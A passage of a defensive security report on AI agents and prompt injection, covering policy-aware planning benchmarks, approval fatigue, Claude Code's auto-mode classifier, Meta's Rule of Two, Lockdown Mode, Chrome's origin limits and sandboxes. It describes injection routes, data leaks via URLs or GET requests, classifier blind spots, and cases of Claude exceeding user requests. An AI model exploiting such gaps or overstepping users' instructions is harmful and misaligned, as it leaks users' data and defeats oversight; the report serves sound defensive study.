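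The researchers define autonomy as the share of consequential actions that an agent can take without human approval while security holds. They measure it with two numbers. For task *i*, let τᵢ be the agent's sequence of tool calls and *v*(τᵢ) the number of those calls that don't comply with the policy and so need approval. Then:

- the approval load is the sum of *v*(τᵢ) over all the tasks the agent completes;
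- TCR@*k* is the share of all tasks that the agent completes with *v*(τᵢ) ≤ *k*.

TCR@0 is the share of tasks completed with no approvals, and TCR@∞ is the ordinary completion rate. The approval load excludes failed tasks, on the grounds that a user would soon stop an agent that kept running into the same block. An agent that fails the hard tasks can therefore appear to need few approvals.

The agent Prudentia keeps the label checks from Fides but changes the planner. In Fides, the planner gets no information about a policy until the policy blocks a call. Prudentia gives its planner the policy for each tool and the current label of the conversation. Before opening a hidden variable, the planner must give a reason for reading the contents and list the tool calls it expects to make afterwards.

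The planner can also ask the user to endorse a piece of text. If an email contains a to-do list with ten items, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions. When the planner doesn't expect to take any consequential actions after reading a text, it opens the text without asking.

In one run, the user wanted a summary of the day's appointments and a password-reset link from a recent email. The policy let the planner read both without asking, because it only had to display the results. But the search had also found a similar email from an AOL address. If the planner had picked that one, it would have displayed a possible phishing link to the user without any check.

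### Results on AgentDojo and WASP

The researchers ran AgentDojo's tasks without attacks and counted the approvals each agent would have needed. These are the averages for GPT-5 over repeated runs:

| Agent | Tasks completed, unlimited approvals | Approval load | Tasks completed, no approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No label tracking | 72.3% | 52.0 | 35.1% |
| Label tracking only | 72.3% | 40.4 | 43.4% |
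| Fides | 78.9% | 41.3 | 57.1% |
| Prudentia | 80.0% | 7.3 | 72.7% |

Prudentia completed about as many tasks with no approvals as the agent without label tracking did with unlimited approvals. It needed roughly one approval per eleven completed tasks.

The improvement depends heavily on the model. With o4-mini, Prudentia's approval load was 19.2, compared with 36.8 for Fides. With o3-mini, the two were close. With GPT-4o, Prudentia did worse, with a load of 23.8 compared with 7.8 for Fides, and it completed fewer tasks without any approvals. The GPT-4o results contradict the paper's claim that policy-aware planning consistently reduces the load. Planning around a policy seems to require a model that reasons well.

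Restricting information flow also takes more computation. On banking tasks with GPT-4o, the average cost per task was 0.4 cents with label tracking only, 1.5 cents with Fides and 3.9 cents with Prudentia. The researchers hadn't yet tried to reduce this cost.

The second benchmark, WASP, tests browser agents on simulated versions of GitLab and Reddit. In each of its 84 cases, the user wants to post a comment or upvote a post, and an attacker has hidden instructions in a post or an issue report. Between 14.6% and 61.1% of the attacks succeeded against the agent without label tracking, depending on the model and the site, including attacks that only diverted the agent from its task. Prudentia hid everything that site users had written, and no attack succeeded. It never needed approval, and it usually completed more tasks because the distracting text no longer reached the planner. On Reddit with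 o4-mini, completion rose from 36.1% to 63.9%.

WASP is close to a best case for this design, because an agent can upvote a post without reading it. If the user asked the agent to follow the repair steps in an issue report, the planner would have to read the report. The planner would then need either an endorsement or approval for nearly every click.

No real users took part in either test. The researchers assumed that a person would approve the harmless actions and stop the harmful ones.

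### Approving without reading

Evidence from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, suggests that this assumption is much too generous. Users approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Because most commands are harmless, this rate doesn't prove that users are careless, so the company also ran a controlled test.

In one experiment, 1,053 paid testers took part in what they thought was a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own code, so they may have been less careful than usual, but that doesn't explain why the rate fell as they saw more prompts.

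Fewer approval prompts should therefore help, but even early in a session, about five in six testers approved the dangerous command. A system that relies on approvals for security needs people to be far more attentive than that.

The kind of question users are asked may matter more than the number of questions. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Many probably reject a plan because they dislike the approach rather than because they have spotted a danger, but they do seem to read it. This favours designs that show the user a whole plan to inspect. Endorsement is riskier, because a user who endorses a hostile to-do list without reading it authorises every item at once.

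Anthropic responded with auto mode, in which a classifier makes most of these decisions. Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans in August 2026, and the company announced a wider rollout to most Claude apps in October. The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the study. In an earlier test, it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user asked for. It also missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts at data theft.

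Auto mode is mainly a filter, but its design includes a flow restriction. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the results of those calls or the agent's explanations. This prevents text on a hostile web page from reaching the classifier directly, and prevents a compromised agent from using explanations to influence the classifier's decision. But it also means the classifier can't tell whether the agent found a job number in a database or made it up.

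Attackers can still look for harmful actions that seem innocent. In August 2026, Willison relayed a researcher's report of an attack on auto mode that worked about 80% of the time.

### The Agents Rule of Two

Since approvals are unreliable, a designer needs to decide which agents can safely work without them. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published on October 31, offers a simple test. It considers whether an agent can:

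- process untrustworthy inputs;
- access sensitive systems or private data;
- change state (for example, by deleting a file) or communicate externally.

Within one session, an agent may have at most two of these properties. If it needs all three, a person or another reliable check must supervise it. The rule extends Willison's lethal trifecta beyond data theft. For example, an email assistant that can delete mail but not send it doesn't have the full trifecta, but it has all three of Meta's properties.

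Meta gives an example of each permitted pair:

| Properties the agent keeps | Example | Limits on the missing property |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted input and private data | Travel assistant | The user confirms every booking or payment, and the agent opens only web addresses from trusted sources |
| Untrusted input and external action | Web research assistant | The browser has none of the user's logins, and the agent gets little private information beyond the request |
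| Private data and external action | Internal coding agent | A filter admits only material from trusted authors, and people review anything it wrongly blocks |

An agent can also change pairs during a session. For example, it could research a subject on the open web and then permanently lose its ability to communicate before opening internal files.

Willison (2025) warmly welcomes the rule in *New prompt injection papers* but objects to Meta's diagram, which labelled each pair of properties "safe". An agent that reads hostile text and can change things may do damage even without access to private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that the second property covers every sensitive system, private or not. An agent without it can therefore act freely only where nothing important is at stake, such as in a sandbox. Meta changed the label to "lower risk".

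The reply makes the rule consistent, but it also makes the second property very broad. Almost any action worth delegating affects something the user cares about, so under an honest reading of the rule, many useful agents have all three properties. The hard part of applying the rule is then deciding which systems count as sensitive.

The rule applies only within a single session, so a stranger's text saved in memory or a calendar entry can still affect a later session with different permissions. Meta says the rule also doesn't cover less serious effects of an injection, such as a misleading answer, and that users may confirm a warning without thinking.

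### Lockdown Mode in ChatGPT

OpenAI's Lockdown Mode mainly removes the third property. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) presented it in February as an optional setting for a small group of people at high risk, such as executives and security teams. In June the company extended it to personal accounts. According to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, a help page that was current in early December 2026, the setting has these effects:

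- Web browsing uses only stored copies of pages, so results may be old or missing.
- ChatGPT may not show images in ordinary replies or fetch them from the web.
- Deep research and agent mode stop working.
- Code written in Canvas, ChatGPT's editing workspace, can't use the network.
- ChatGPT can't download files to analyse, although the user can still upload them.
- On personal accounts, connected apps lose live access to outside services, and can't make changes, where this would conflict with the protections.

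When the model opens stored pages, no live browsing request leaves OpenAI's network, so an attacker can't learn anything from which addresses the model opens or in what order. One attack on Claude's web tool used such requests to spell out a user's name.

Lockdown Mode doesn't keep hostile text out, so an instruction in an uploaded file can still make ChatGPT give a wrong answer. It also leaves memory unchanged, and users can turn the mode off for a single chat. In principle, text saved to memory from a hostile file while the mode is on could affect a chat where it is off. Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, keeps its own network settings.

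In workplaces, administrators choose which apps remain available. OpenAI advises them not to let any app, even a trusted one, make changes unless they can confirm that an attacker couldn't see the result.

OpenAI says the mode substantially reduces the risk of data theft but doesn't eliminate it. OpenAI's announcement and help page give no measurements, so the case for the mode depends on which routes it closes for data to leave. Users can't tell from these pages how often data still gets out through an app that an administrator has allowed.

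### Site restrictions for Chrome's agent

Browsers normally enforce the same-origin policy, which stops a page on one site from reading the user's data on another. An agent that can read and type on every open site can carry data across that boundary. The University of Washington's *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* describes using ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser, to steal data from one site through another. It also reports that Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet met the preconditions for this attack, provided that an injection succeeded.

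Google restricts Chrome's agent to origins relevant to the task. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes two lists of origins. The agent can read from origins on the first, and can also click and type on those on the second. A gating function that never sees web content decides whether to add an origin. If a shopping page contains an advertisement from an unrelated origin, the browser doesn't show the advertisement to the model.

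The version Google first released kept only the second list, so it seems not to have separated the sites the agent may read from those it may write to. That separation would stop private data on one site from reaching another.

Chrome also uses ordinary code to block any web address the model writes that isn't a known public one, so the model can't invent an address that contains a secret. A second model, the User Alignment Critic, checks each action against the user's goal. It receives a description of the action but no unfiltered web content. The user must approve visits to sensitive sites, such as banks, and the use of saved passwords. The agent also tries to pause before making purchases or sending messages, but this depends partly on a model recognising those actions.

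In a later description of Chrome's auto browse feature, Google Cloud still lists the critic and the origin limits among the feature's main protections. Parker gives no attack success rates, but says Google continually tests the agent with automated attacks and pays outside researchers up to $20,000 for demonstrating a serious breach.

### Sandboxes in coding agents

Coding agents run commands on the user's computer, so their makers rely more on the operating system to restrict them. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex starts with no network access, can usually change files only in the current project folder, and must ask before going beyond these limits. Users can turn on network access, which OpenAI labels "Elevated Risk". Without it, an agent can't install a missing software package or look up current documentation.

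The cloud version offers choices in between. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes a list of allowed domains, with a preset for sites that supply common software packages. Users can also limit the agent to GET, HEAD and OPTIONS, the types of web request normally used to fetch information. This limit would stop most ordinary uploads, such as the one in the attack on Claude Cowork, but an agent could still put a secret in the address of a GET request. The limit therefore protects little unless the domain list is also short.

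Claude Code has a similar sandbox, which users can turn on. According to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, it blocks changes to files outside the working folder and sends network traffic through a proxy that checks the domain. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* presents this as a way to reduce approval prompts, since the user sets the boundaries once instead of judging every command. When a command tries to reach a new domain, the user can refuse, allow it once or allow it permanently. A hurried user may allow it permanently, which leaves a lasting gap in the sandbox's protection.

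Anthropic says the sandbox restricts only shell commands. Claude Code's file tools, its connections to outside tools and the user's automatic scripts still run directly on the computer. To cover those, the user has to run the whole program inside a container or a virtual machine. Anthropic also warns that any sandbox with network access can leak whatever the agent can read, and Claude Code's domain filter does not inspect the traffic it lets through.

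These pages describe how the sandboxes work but report no tests of how often data escapes from them. The public figures for both products come from a test of their approval systems. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex's Auto-review mode. With Codex's restrictions off, 19.03% succeeded. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review about a week before Anthropic published the comparison.

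### Fixed attacks and short tasks

The Trajectory Labs result is weak evidence of how much protection auto mode adds, because the attacks rarely worked even without it. With all permission checks off, the same generation of Claude models let through only 0.09% of the attacks on average. The attacks' designers had optimised them against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and didn't adapt them to auto mode, as an attacker who studied the product could.

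Repeating each scenario ten times also makes the sample look larger than it is. If each scenario counts once, 72 failures are statistically compatible with about 4% of similar scenarios being vulnerable. The test left out the safeguards in each company's own browser extension, so a real deployment could be safer or less safe than the tested setup.

Alpay and Alpay note that a single leaked marker proves there is a leak, but finding none doesn't rule one out. Finding none is more convincing if the system removed the forbidden item before the model could see it, because the result should then hold for other models too.

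Benchmark tasks are also much shorter than real work. WASP tasks took about five to nine turns, and Prudentia's longest AgentDojo tasks averaged about twelve with o4-mini. A coding agent may work for hours, reading hundreds of files and web pages. Suppose the planner has a 2% chance at each step of needing to open untrusted text. It would avoid this 82% of the time over ten steps, but less than 2% of the time over 200. After it opens such text without an endorsement, every later consequential action in that conversation needs approval. A design that rarely interrupts the user in a benchmark could therefore interrupt constantly during a day's work, when the user is already approving prompts out of habit.
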